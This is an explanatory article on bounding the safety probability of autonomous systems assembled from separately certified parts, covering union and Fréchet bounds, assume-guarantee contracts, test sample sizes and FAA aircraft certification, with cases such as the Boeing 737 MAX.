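# Probability bounds for autonomous systems built from separately certified components

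## What a component certificate says and how probabilities combine

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for long stretches without a person directing each step, such as a driverless car, a robot in a care home or a software agent built on a language model. Companies assemble such systems from parts. They may buy the radar from one supplier and the braking unit from another, train the perception software in-house and rent the language model. Someone usually tests each part before it goes into the product, often long before the product exists, so the evidence is in separate documents that each cover one part.

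The whole system has to be safe, however, and testing it is slow and expensive. Engineers and regulators would therefore like to use the evidence about each part to calculate a minimum probability that the system is safe. George Boole studied this problem in 1854, and by the middle of the twentieth century Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding had found the best possible bounds for its simplest form. Those bounds differ sharply between systems in which every part has to work and systems whose parts back each other up. They also depend on how the testers chose their trials, although this doesn't appear in the arithmetic.

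### Components, chains and redundancy

A self-driving warehouse cart, for example, must stop when a person steps in front of it. A camera unit detects the person, a controller decides to brake, and a brake stops the wheels. Each is a component, a part tested or certified separately from the rest. A component certificate is a documented claim that the component meets its requirement with at least a stated probability under stated conditions. The camera unit might be certified to detect a standing adult within ten metres, in indoor lighting, at least 99 times out of 100.

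Here an occasion, which engineers call a demand, is one person stepping in front of the cart. Other systems need other units, such as failures per hour or per flight, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that choosing the unit takes judgement. Flight-control electronics are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may describe them better than a rate per hour. Figures from certificates that use different units cannot be added until they are converted to the same unit.

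The cart's three components form a chain, which means every component must work for the system to be safe. If the maker adds a second brake, and either brake alone can stop the cart, the two brakes form a redundancy, which means at least one of them must work for the system to be safe. Some designs require a stated number of components to work, such as two out of three. A system-level guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the assembled system is safe in use.

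### Bounds from the separate probabilities alone

Let p be the probability that a component works on a demand and q = 1 − p the probability that it fails. Suppose the certificates give p as 0.99 for the camera, 0.98 for the controller and 0.97 for the brake, and suppose for now that these figures are exact. Over 10,000 demands, the expected number of failures is 100 for the camera, 200 for the controller and 300 for the brake. The certificates don't specify how often these failures occur on the same demand. At worst they never do, and the cart fails to stop 600 times. At best the camera and the controller fail only when the brake also fails, and the cart fails to stop 300 times. The probability that the chain is safe is therefore between 0.94 and 0.97.

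The general proof is the same count. Let N be the number of components that fail on a given demand. The average of N is q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ, because averages add whether or not the quantities depend on each other. The chain fails exactly when N is 1 or more, and the share of demands with N ≥ 1 cannot exceed the average of N. So the probability of failure is at most the sum of the q's, which is Boole's inequality, or the union bound. In the other direction, the chain works only when its weakest component works. Together:

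max(0, 1 − (q₁ + … + qₙ)) ≤ P(chain safe) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Versions of this formula are named after Fréchet, Hoeffding and Bonferroni. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, apply it to software agents that hand work to one another. They note that each end of the range can occur exactly, under some pattern of failures, so narrowing the range requires information beyond the separate probabilities.

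An engineer who assumed independence would multiply instead: 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9411. Without that assumption, the floor is 0.94. The two are close because the product equals 1 minus the sum of the q's, which is the floor, plus terms in which two or three q's are multiplied together, and here those terms come to about 0.0011. For a chain of good components, then, assuming independence raises the figure very little. Dependence may even help. With two components, as Bhardwaj and colleagues show, the true reliability of the chain exceeds the product by exactly the covariance of the two successes, so components that tend to fail together make the chain more reliable than the product suggests. The product is too optimistic only when failures tend not to occur together, and for the cart the error is then at most 0.0011.

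The lower bound on the chain's reliability falls as the components' failure probabilities add up. For a hundred components at 0.999 each, it is still 0.90. For four components at 0.75 each, it is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, which guarantees nothing, whereas independence would have given 0.316. No method could get a higher bound from these four reliabilities alone, because each component might fail on a different quarter of the demands. Each would then work 75% of the time, but the chain would never work. In general, the bound is zero when the average reliability of m components is 1 − 1/m or less, which is 0.75 for four components and 0.95 for twenty.

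Backups behave quite differently. Let each of the cart's two brakes fail on 1 demand in 10,000 (a better brake than the one above). If the failures are independent, both brakes fail together on 1 demand in 100 million. Without independence the only thing the certificates establish is that both brakes cannot fail together more often than the better one fails:

P(all fail) ≤ min(q₁, …, qₙ)

The worst case is possible because the two brakes might fail on exactly the same demands. The pair would then fail once in 10,000 demands, and the second brake would add no protection. Two separate certificates therefore cannot justify a stronger claim for the pair than for the better brake alone.

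| Arrangement | Lowest possible failure probability | If failures are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three, failing on 1%, 2% and 3% of demands | 3% | 5.9% | 6% |
| Chain of 100, each failing on 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Chain of four, each failing on 25% | 25% | 68% | 100% |
| Two backups, each failing on 1 demand in 10,000 | 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

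A co-failure occurs when two or more components fail on the same occasion. In a chain, co-failures are a small correction to a total that the certificates already determine. In a redundancy, the only danger is co-failure, and a certificate for one component contains no information about it. Even a rare common cause, meaning one event or flaw that makes several components fail together, can make the true probability much higher than the product. Suppose 1 in 100 of each brake's failures has a common cause, such as a power cut that disables both brakes, and the rest are independent of the other brake. The pair then fails about once in a million demands, a hundred times as often as the product suggests.

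Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked a similar example for voting. Three versions of a program each give a wrong output on one execution in a million, the program runs once a second, and the system fails if two versions are wrong on the same execution. Under independence, the probability of failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, they write, it could be anywhere from 0 to about 1 in 100. Their upper figure is somewhat too high because it counts every hour in which any version errs. A failed vote requires at least two wrong outputs, so the counting argument above halves the figure to roughly 1 in 200, which is still about half a million times the probability under independence.

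### The chain rule and assume-guarantee contracts

Someone who knows more than the separate probabilities can do better than the bounds. The exact formula for a chain is the chain rule of conditional probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The bar means "given". The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two events, and repeating the step with C extends it to three. It holds whether or not the events are independent. Suppose the controller fails on 2% of demands, and half of those failures fall on the 1% of demands where the camera also fails. On the other 99% of demands, the controller fails 1 time in 99, so the second factor is 98/99, or 0.9899, instead of the certified 0.98. The camera and controller then both work on 98% of demands, whereas multiplying their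 certified probabilities gives 97.02%.

But certificates seldom supply these factors. The rule requires knowing how often the controller works on the demands on which this particular camera has worked. The controller's maker probably tested it with simulated distances and never saw this camera.

Contracts are the standard way to get from component guarantees to a guarantee for the whole system. The idea comes from programming, where each piece of a program can have a precondition and a postcondition, and a programmer may connect two pieces if the postcondition of the first implies the precondition of the second. An assume-guarantee contract extends this to components that sometimes fail. Under such a contract, a component delivers a certain property with at least a stated probability, provided its inputs and surroundings satisfy a stated assumption. For the cart, the contracts might be as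 follows.

- Camera: given indoor lighting and a clean lens, the reported distance to the nearest person is right to within 10 centimetres.
- Controller: given a distance right to within 10 centimetres, the brake command goes out within a tenth of a second.
- Brake: given a brake command and a dry floor, the cart stops within a metre.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this scheme for agents built on language models, with a care-home robot as its running example. Each of the three layers is a component that checks or constrains behaviour at one stage between the instruction and the physical action, and each layer's guarantee secures the next layer's assumption. The probability that the agent is safe is the product of three probabilities: that the first layer's guarantee holds, that the second's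 holds given the first, and that the third's holds given the first two.

Whether two contracts fit together is partly a question of logic. Bhardwaj and colleagues list four conditions for connecting one agent to another. The first agent's output must be of a type that the second accepts. The first agent's guarantee, together with a condition on the hand-over, must imply the second agent's assumption. The first agent must have no permission to do what the second agent's rules forbid. And if the first agent has just recovered from an error, the state it leaves behind must still satisfy the second agent's assumption. Multiplying the probabilities also requires that, once the hand-over has succeeded, the second agent's success does not depend on anything else that happened inside the first. The product must also include the reliability of the hand-over itself. In the cart, the hand-over would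 be the cable between controller and brake, which might not be covered by either supplier's certificate.

The brake's contract assumes a brake command and a dry floor. The controller supplies the command, but no component ensures that the floor is dry. The system-level guarantee therefore keeps that assumption and covers only dry floors. The assumption becomes part of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system has approval to operate. If the floor is wet on 1% of demands, and nothing stops the cart from driving then, that 1% is added to the sum of failure probabilities and the lower bound for the cart drops from 0.94 to 0.93.

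The contract includes the assumption of a dry floor, but a contract can pass on only the assumptions that somebody knew about. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a moderately critical program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite-positioning signals. The program had no use for location, and the programmers had deliberately avoided any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

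### Certificates for every input and certificates on average

Two certificates can both give a probability of 0.99 but differ greatly in how an engineer may use them. In an every-input certificate, the probability holds for each input the assumption allows, while in an average certificate it holds only on average over the inputs used in testing.

Probabilities from every-input certificates multiply along a chain. Suppose the first component works, delivering an allowed input to the second, with probability at least p₁, and the second has an every-input certificate at p₂. When the first component works, the second receives some mixture of allowed inputs and works with probability at least p₂ on each of them. Its average over the mixture is therefore also at least p₂, whatever the weights, so P(second works | first worked) ≥ p₂. The chain rule then gives a probability of at least p₁ × p₂ that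 both work, and repeating the argument adds one factor for each further component. With certificates of this kind, the cart has a proven floor of 0.9411, and a chain of four components at 0.75 each has a floor of 0.316, where the sum gave no useful bound.

The proof requires that, on a given input, the second component works with probability p₂ regardless of what happened in the first. A shared power supply could violate this condition even when every input looks ordinary. The product lower bound then no longer holds, and the engineer has to use the lower bound from the sum, which is 0.94 for the cart.

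Every-input certificates are also scarce, particularly for software. Butler and Finelli observe that a program answers each input either correctly or incorrectly, and that chance enters through the environment that supplies the inputs. A deterministic program therefore succeeds on a given input with probability 1 or 0, so an every-input certificate at 0.99 would amount to a proof that the program is right on all allowed inputs. Intermediate probabilities make sense for components with their own randomness, such as a noisy sensor or a language model that samples its answers. Even then, a tester would have to run many trials on each input or find a mathematical argument that covers all of them. Testers normally have a success rate over a collection of inputs, which supports an average certificate.

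Average reliabilities from separate certificates cannot always be multiplied, because a layer may receive a different mix of inputs in the assembled system than it did in testing. Suppose a layer fails on 10 of 1,000 test inputs and so scores 0.99. In the assembled system, an earlier layer passes on only 100 of those inputs, including the 10 bad ones, perhaps because it settles all the easy cases itself. The later layer's reliability on the inputs that reach it is then 0.90, even though it hasn't changed and the earlier layer may be working perfectly. Multiplying its test score by 1 for a perfect earlier layer would still give 0.99.

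The failure rate depends on whether one counts requests or actions. The system still fails on 10 of every 1,000 requests it receives, provided that the 900 blocked requests are harmless, but it fails on 10 of every 100 actions it carries out. The second rate is the relevant one if people whose requests the first layer blocks keep submitting others until one passes.

If the earlier component passes a share r of the inputs covered by the average certificate, the failure rate among them can rise from q to at most q/r, since a filter can concentrate failures but cannot add to them. In the example, this worst case is 0.01/0.1 = 0.10. In an ordinary chain, the filter is the requirement that the first component worked, so r = p₁ and the chain rule gives a lower bound of p₁ × (1 − q₂/p₁) = p₁ − q₂ = 1 − q₁ − q₂, the same as the sum bound. Average certificates therefore justify the sum bound along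 a chain, but not the product.

Even the sum is valid only if all the q's refer to the same stream of demands, the one the system meets in use. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Ladkin describes critical software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of input values switches on. That combination never appears in the records of past operation. A new customer's inputs match the records except for one infrequent input, which is that combination, so the software occasionally fails for a reason the records could not have revealed. He concludes that past and future inputs must have identical distributions, and that engineers must take "identical" literally. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point from experience with operating systems, whose reliability varies greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to characterise two environments so that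 a reliability figure for one could be converted into a figure for the other.

Hamlet, Mason and Woit (2001) describe the dilemma this creates for a component's developer. The developer cannot know how buyers will use the component and so cannot certify it for arbitrary use, but if every buyer has to certify it again, ready-made components lose much of their appeal. They propose that the developer publish measurements that do not depend on a pattern of use, and that the buyer supply the pattern. The layer in the example above could come with two figures, 1.00 on the 900 easy inputs and 0.90 on the 100 hard ones. A buyer whose system sends it only hard inputs would then know to use 0.90. Each figure is still an average over its class, so the method depends on how well the classes are chosen, but it brings an average certificate somewhat closer to one that holds for every input.

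### Probability and confidence

So far we have assumed that the camera's reliability is known to be exactly 0.99. But it has to be estimated from a finite number of trials, and the estimate can be wrong. A certificate based on tests therefore also includes a confidence level, which is how often the method behind the certificate yields a true claim. "At least 0.999, at 95% confidence" means that if the reliability were below 0.999, the test would have led to this certificate at most one time in 20.

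People often mistake a confidence level for the probability that the claim is true. Even Ladkin describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property. This is loose, because the software either has the property or lacks it, and the 19 in 20 describes the test procedure. To get a probability for the claim itself, one has to start with a prior belief and update it on the evidence, which is the Bayesian method Littlewood and Strigini prefer. In their calculation, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one.

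Confidence levels combine through the same inequality as failures. If each of the cart's three certificates comes from a method that errs at most 5% of the time, the probability that at least one is false is at most 15%, and the system-level floor of 0.94 holds at 85% confidence. With twenty such certificates, the guaranteed confidence is zero. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error probability among the certificates beforehand. Bhardwaj and colleagues do this for a bound that also uses measured co-failures. They estimate J quantities with a total permitted error probability of η, allowing each estimate η/(2J) on either side. By the union bound, all J intervals are then correct at once with probability at least 1 − η.

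### How many trials it takes

A certificate requires the fewest trials when none of them fails. If the true failure probability were 1 in 1,000 or worse, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials would be at most 0.999ⁿ. Keeping that probability to 5% or less requires n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 trials. Ladkin gives the rounded figures, 3,000 trials for 95% confidence and 4,600 for 99%. If one trial fails, the requirement at 95% confidence rises from 3,000 to about 4,700. A target failure probability ten times smaller requires about ten times as many trials.

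Suppose the system is a chain of three layers and the maker wants the same result, failure below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, from tests of the layers alone. If the maker divides both the allowed failure probability and the 5% chance of error equally among the layers, each layer must be shown to fail less than 1 time in 3,000, at a confidence of 1 − 0.05/3, or 98.3%. The formula becomes ln(0.05/3) / ln(1 − 1/3,000), which gives about 12,300 failure-free trials for each layer and nearly 37,000 in all, compared with 3,000 for testing the whole system.

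Much of that increase comes from the equal split, which suppliers need if each is to certify a layer without seeing the others' results. An analyst who holds all three test records needs fewer trials, because the records can be treated as one experiment. If the three sets of trials are drawn independently, the probability that every layer passes n trials without a failure is at most e^(−n(q₁ + q₂ + q₃)). About 3,000 failure-free trials per layer are then enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the three failure probabilities sum to less than 1 in 1,000. A laboratory can make its test draws independent, and the bound holds whether or not the layers fail independently in use. The total is still about 9,000 trials, against 3,000.

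All of these numbers depend on proper trials, for which Ladkin sets strict conditions. Testers must detect every failure, including any that another failure masks. The software must start each trial from the same defined state, or testers must recognise and discard the trials where it doesn't. A function that resets after each use, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, can meet these conditions. An operating system hardly can, because a trial would have to run from start-up to shut-down, and the exact sequence of inputs in between will probably never occur twice. A log of 100 million failure-free hours for such a system is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

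Given these figures, a maker needs a reason to test layers at all, and the obvious one is cost. With the equal split, testing by layer is cheaper if a layer trial costs on average less than about a twelfth as much as a trial of the whole system, and with pooled records, less than a third as much. A computer can run the cart's controller through 12,300 simulated encounters overnight, while 3,000 encounters with the real cart and a dummy would take a crew weeks. Makers can also reuse results. Littlewood and Strigini note that figures for individual parts may come from earlier products that contained the same modules. Such evidence costs almost nothing, so long as the earlier products met the same kind of demands. When the maker replaces one component, the certificates for the others may remain valid. But Bensalem and colleagues point out that after a change of language model, the structure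 of the contracts carries over but someone must estimate the layers' probabilities again from new runs.

None of this solves the problem for redundant components. Thirty thousand clean trials of each brake would show, at 95% confidence, that each fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Further separate trials could lower both bounds, but the bound for the pair would never be lower than the better brake's. Showing directly that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands would take 300 million clean trials of both brakes together.

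A trial of the whole system also tests things that belong to no component, such as the cable between controller and brake. Calculations based on the components omit these unless someone thought to include them. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the model linking the components to the whole system is often derived from the design, so it tends to omit the designers' own errors, such as a program that jumps to the wrong module or a case missing from the specification.

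## Airliners: approved parts, but certification of the whole aircraft

Airliners rely on backups, such as two or more engines, several hydraulic systems and duplicate flight computers. Separate component certificates give almost no useful bound on the chance that all the backups fail together, yet regulators expect manufacturers to show that each of the worst failures occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To meet this requirement, manufacturers also provide evidence about whether components can fail together, and the regulator then certifies the aircraft as a whole.

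The current US guidance is *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2024. It describes one acceptable way to comply with the FAA's rule on aircraft systems. ARP4761A, a standard that the engineering society SAE published in 2023, gives detailed instructions for the analyses.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The analysis starts with the functions the aircraft must perform. Engineers list the ways in which each function could fail, such as a loss of all braking, and call each one a failure condition. They classify each condition by its worst effects, and the class determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

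| Class | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

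A catastrophic condition must meet one more requirement: no single failure may cause it, however improbable that failure is.

The numbers date from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should occur less than once per 10 million flight hours. Checking that total for a real aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one per billion flight hours.

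By the union bound, these shares keep the total within 1 in 10 million, whether or not the conditions are independent. This holds only if there are no more than 100 conditions and the engineers have found them all. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, any one condition at its limit has about a 1 in 10 chance of occurring at least once. By the same arithmetic, we would expect about ten catastrophic failures in the fleet if all 100 conditions were at their limits. The FAA doesn't treat the figures as goals for the accident rate, and says it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

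### A small fault tree in numbers

A fault tree works backwards from a failure condition to the component failures that could produce it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the condition, engineers add their probabilities. If several must happen together, they multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

Suppose the loss of a flight-control function would be catastrophic, and two identical channels can each provide it. Each channel has a sensor that fails 6 times in a million hours and a computer that fails 4 times in a million. A channel needs both parts, so it fails about 10 times in a million hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. On a one-hour flight, both channels fail with probability 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit. The computer's supplier therefore has to meet a rate of 4 failures per million hours. Test and service records can support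 that figure, but they could never directly support 1 in a billion.

The probability of losing both channels, averaged per flight hour, is higher on longer flights because a channel that fails early leaves the aircraft on one channel for the rest of the flight. On a ten-hour flight, each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and both fail with probability 10⁻⁸. Dividing by ten hours gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the same equipment only just meets the limit.

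If both channels draw power from a single unit, a failure of that unit disables both. Suppose the unit fails once in 10 million hours, which makes it a hundred times more reliable than a channel. The probability of losing the function on a one-hour flight is then 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. That is a thousand times higher than before and a hundred times the limit, although every component still meets its own requirement. A more reliable power unit wouldn't make the design acceptable, because a single failure could still cause the catastrophe.

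The designer might add a standby battery. If the battery is dead on 1 flight in 1,000, the shared supply fails completely with probability 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁰, and the total is about 2 in 10 billion. But a dead battery may go unnoticed for months. The FAA calls this a latent failure. Where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden, the FAA sets a separate limit on each. The hidden failure should be present no more than 1 time in 1,000, and the other should occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours.

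The agency's worked example shows why the total isn't enough. Its tree has seven combinations of failures, with a total probability of about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, so it passes on the total but fails both limits. One hidden fault, which maintenance checks for only every 1,000 hours, is present on 4 in 1,000 flights, and on those flights one more failure would be catastrophic. Another hidden fault is rare, but once it is present, either of two further failures would be catastrophic, and their combined rate is 3 per 100,000 hours.

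### The search for common causes

On their own, the two certificates in the example would show only that both channels fail together no more than once in 100,000 hours. Lowering that bound to once in 10 billion hours requires the channels to fail independently. The FAA puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer by counting any set of failures not shown to be independent as a single failure. If the manufacturer cannot show that the two channels fail independently, the design therefore breaks the rule against single failures.

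Engineers look for evidence of independence in several ways. In a zonal safety analysis, they check each area of the aircraft for what sits close together, including how different installers have routed cables. In a particular risk analysis, they take an event from outside the system, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning or a fire, and trace everything it could damage. In a common mode analysis, they examine the places where the fault tree multiplies probabilities and ask whether one mistake in specification, manufacture or maintenance could cause the failures in both branches. The FAA's list of possible common causes includes a sensor that supplies several systems and a thermal cut-out that disconnects more than one component.

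These analyses result in a judgement that the remaining dependence is small enough to ignore, but they don't produce a probability of co-failure. The calculated figure depends on that judgement. If the engineers in the example overlooked a common cause that occurs once in 100 million hours, the true risk would be ten times the limit. No test programme before certification would be long enough to reveal the cause.

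### Why software has a level instead of a failure rate

Sensors and power units fail from wear and chance, so their makers can measure a rate. Software has no such process, and any error in it was there from the beginning. If both channels run the same program, an error that disables one will probably disable the other at the same moment. (Using separately written programs doesn't settle the matter, as the next section explains.)

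Manufacturers once tested simple systems exhaustively to find design errors. The FAA regards this as impossible or impractical for complex systems and instead accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code. More severe possible failures require more of this work. The software standard DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for level D. At level A, testers must show that each condition in a program's decisions can by itself change the decision's outcome. According to the standard, a level does not imply any failure rate, so an engineer cannot use level A to justify entering a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in a fault tree.

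Measuring the failure rate by testing would take too long. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which is a tenth of the hourly rate the FAA allows. On average, its first failure would come after 10 billion hours, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. At the FAA's limit, the first failure would still take about 11 years on average with 10,000 copies, and a claim at 95% confidence would require about three times as many hours without a failure.

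Extrapolating from debugging would also require impractically long testing. Testers remove each error they find, the program fails less often, and a "reliability growth model" predicts how the trend will continue. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed the first six errors. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and at ten inputs a second the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the figures ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

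Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the program had been tested for 22 times the mean time to failure it had reached, and after 130 failures, for 70 times. They explain that testers find and fix the errors that cause frequent failures early, and each remaining error rarely causes one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures could rule that out.

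Systems that seldom have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough for their target. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to it.

Regulators knew about this problem when they approved the first airliners that depended on software for control. As *Design for Validation* reports, Brian Perry, who headed avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified. Littlewood and Strigini object that the limit of 1 in a billion excludes software faults, and argue that it is unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk. The FAA holds that numbers only supplement engineering judgement,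 and that the method has worked in service. The service record is evidence about software as well as hardware, but only for programs that have already flown, and it provides no figure for a new one. The calculated guarantee for a new aircraft therefore covers only physical failures and assumes that no design error matters.

The pilots have no failure rate in the tree either. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If the crew can recognise a warning and responding isn't too much work, the analysis may assume that they respond successfully, which amounts to giving success a probability of 1.

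### What the approval of a part covers

Regulators certify the whole aircraft, but they also approve some parts separately. A Technical Standard Order (TSO) is an FAA minimum standard for one type of equipment, such as a radio altimeter or a tyre. A company with a TSO authorisation may make the article and mark it as compliant, but installing it in an aircraft requires a separate approval.

A TSO authorisation is a component certificate with a stated assumption. The maker has tested the equipment under specified heat, vibration and electrical interference, and the installer can reuse those results. The FAA asks the installer to confirm that conditions in the aircraft are no more severe than those in the tests, and that the equipment in normal use doesn't disturb anything else. The installer must also determine how a failure of the equipment would affect this particular aircraft, which the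 maker usually can't know.

Similarly, under FAA guidance from 2004, a developer can have the agency accept a reusable software component, such as an operating system, and later projects can count the same evidence toward their own certification. The developer must tell the integrator what limitations apply and which objectives remain open, and the integrator must meet those objectives in the new system.

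In older aircraft, each function had its own computer. Newer ones use integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share computers and networks. DO-297, the industry standard for these systems, divides acceptance into steps: first the shared platform and the individual applications, then the integrated system, and finally its installation in the aircraft. Evidence from early steps can carry over to another project, but it doesn't replace the last step.

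Reuse also has a commercial obstacle. When someone modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA may accept a simple statement that the old safety assessment still applies. But a company that wants to modify another firm's aircraft may not have that assessment, and may have to recreate it if the owner refuses to release it.

### Rushby's conditions for modular certification

The move to shared computers raised the question of whether certificates for the components could be combined into a certificate for the aircraft. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, argues that in general they cannot. Engineers are used to deducing a system's behaviour from its components and the interfaces between them, but those interfaces describe normal operation. Certification is largely concerned with failures, and a failed component can affect others through routes that the interface descriptions don't include.

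His example is Concorde's tyres. In normal operation, a tyre affects the rest of the aircraft by carrying its weight and, after take-off, by giving off heat in the wheel bay. A tyre supplier could test strength, durability and grip against those needs. In 2000 a tyre burst during take-off, debris struck the wing, fuel escaped from a tank and caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. The same tyre might pose no such danger in an aircraft with its tanks elsewhere, so only someone who examined the tyre and the aircraft together could have found the danger.

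Rushby therefore considers a narrower case, in which software for several functions shares computers in one particular aircraft. He asks whether engineers can certify each program using only assumptions about the others. For instance, an engine controller and a thrust reverser exchange data, so each would have an assume-guarantee contract with assumptions about the other. Ordinary contracts describe working components, but for certification the reverser's assumptions must also describe what the engine controller does after it has failed.

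He sets these conditions:

- Partitioning: a failed program can affect others only by sending wrong data or doing its own job wrongly. It cannot overwrite their memory, use up their computing time or block their messages. Something outside the programs must enforce this, since nobody can rely on a failed program to behave. In integrated avionics the shared communication system does it, and that system needs a certificate of its own.
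- Normal and abnormal contracts: each component has a guarantee for normal operation and weaker guarantees for when it, or a component it depends on, has failed. The reverser might promise to stay closed if engine data stop arriving.
- Controlled failure: engineers rank faults and guarantees by severity. A component with a fault at one level, whose neighbours all deliver at that level or better, must itself deliver at that level or better. Otherwise a small fault in one program could cause a larger fault in the next, and so on through the aircraft.

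Each component must also perform its own function safely under every combination of faults that the contracts allow for. The reasoning is circular, since the reverser's guarantee relies on the engine controller's, which may rely on the reverser's. A careless argument of this form can lead to a false conclusion. Rushby points to a rule by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan that avoids this error, and checked the rule with a theorem prover.

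The conditions affect how components should exchange data. If a sender waits for an acknowledgement to make the transfer more reliable, and the receiver fails, the sender waits for a reply that never comes, so the failure spreads to the sender. Rushby recommends that no component let another control its progress. The receiver should instead cope with old or missing data, for example by setting a stored value to zero after reading it so that it can tell whether a new one has arrived.

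This scheme makes dependence between components manageable without assuming that there is none. However, it provides only a logical guarantee that the system is safe if faults stay within the kinds and numbers that the contracts allow. To turn this into a probability, someone has to estimate how often faults exceed those limits or the partitioning fails, and add these figures to the chance of failure. Those estimates have to account for common causes. The scheme also certifies each program for use in a particular aircraft, and the certificate would not automatically hold in another.

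### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

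Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. A major condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply to it, so the classification permitted a design that relied on one sensor. Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted tail movement and counteract it within seconds.

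The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested it in a simulator by making the tail move, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a control-column shaker that warns of a stall, as well as warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what MCAS was doing while these other alarms were active.

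The sensor fault was therefore a common cause that both created the hazard and made the safeguard less likely to work. Boeing had evidence about how pilots respond when the tail moves, but the chain rule requires the probability of their response when the tail moves because a sensor has failed. In its guidance, the FAA now tells manufacturers to look for events that could damage both a system and its safeguard.

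No single team's assessment covered this path from sensor to software to warnings to crew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. Rushby's conditions would at least have required the missing contract entry specifying what MCAS does when its sensor is wrong. The original MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in that case, which fails the test of controlled failure. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, and a pilot can override it with the control column.

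Congress responded in 2020 with a law requiring manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly, and the FAA's 2024 guidance implements that requirement. Manufacturers should now also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. They can still count a recognisable and manageable response as successful, so the assessment depends heavily on how realistic the simulator trials are.

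### Is safety a property of the whole system?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the system, not of its components. She distinguishes safety from reliability because components can all meet their requirements and still cause an accident through the way they interact. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs produced a brief false landing signal when they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The sensors and software each worked as specified, but the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the ground.

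If she is right, adding up component failure probabilities leaves out accidents in which no component fails. The FAA accepts part of her argument. It allows manufacturers to assess systems one by one where the interfaces are few and simple, but warns that several minor or major failure conditions can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. It also expects a final assessment of the whole aircraft.

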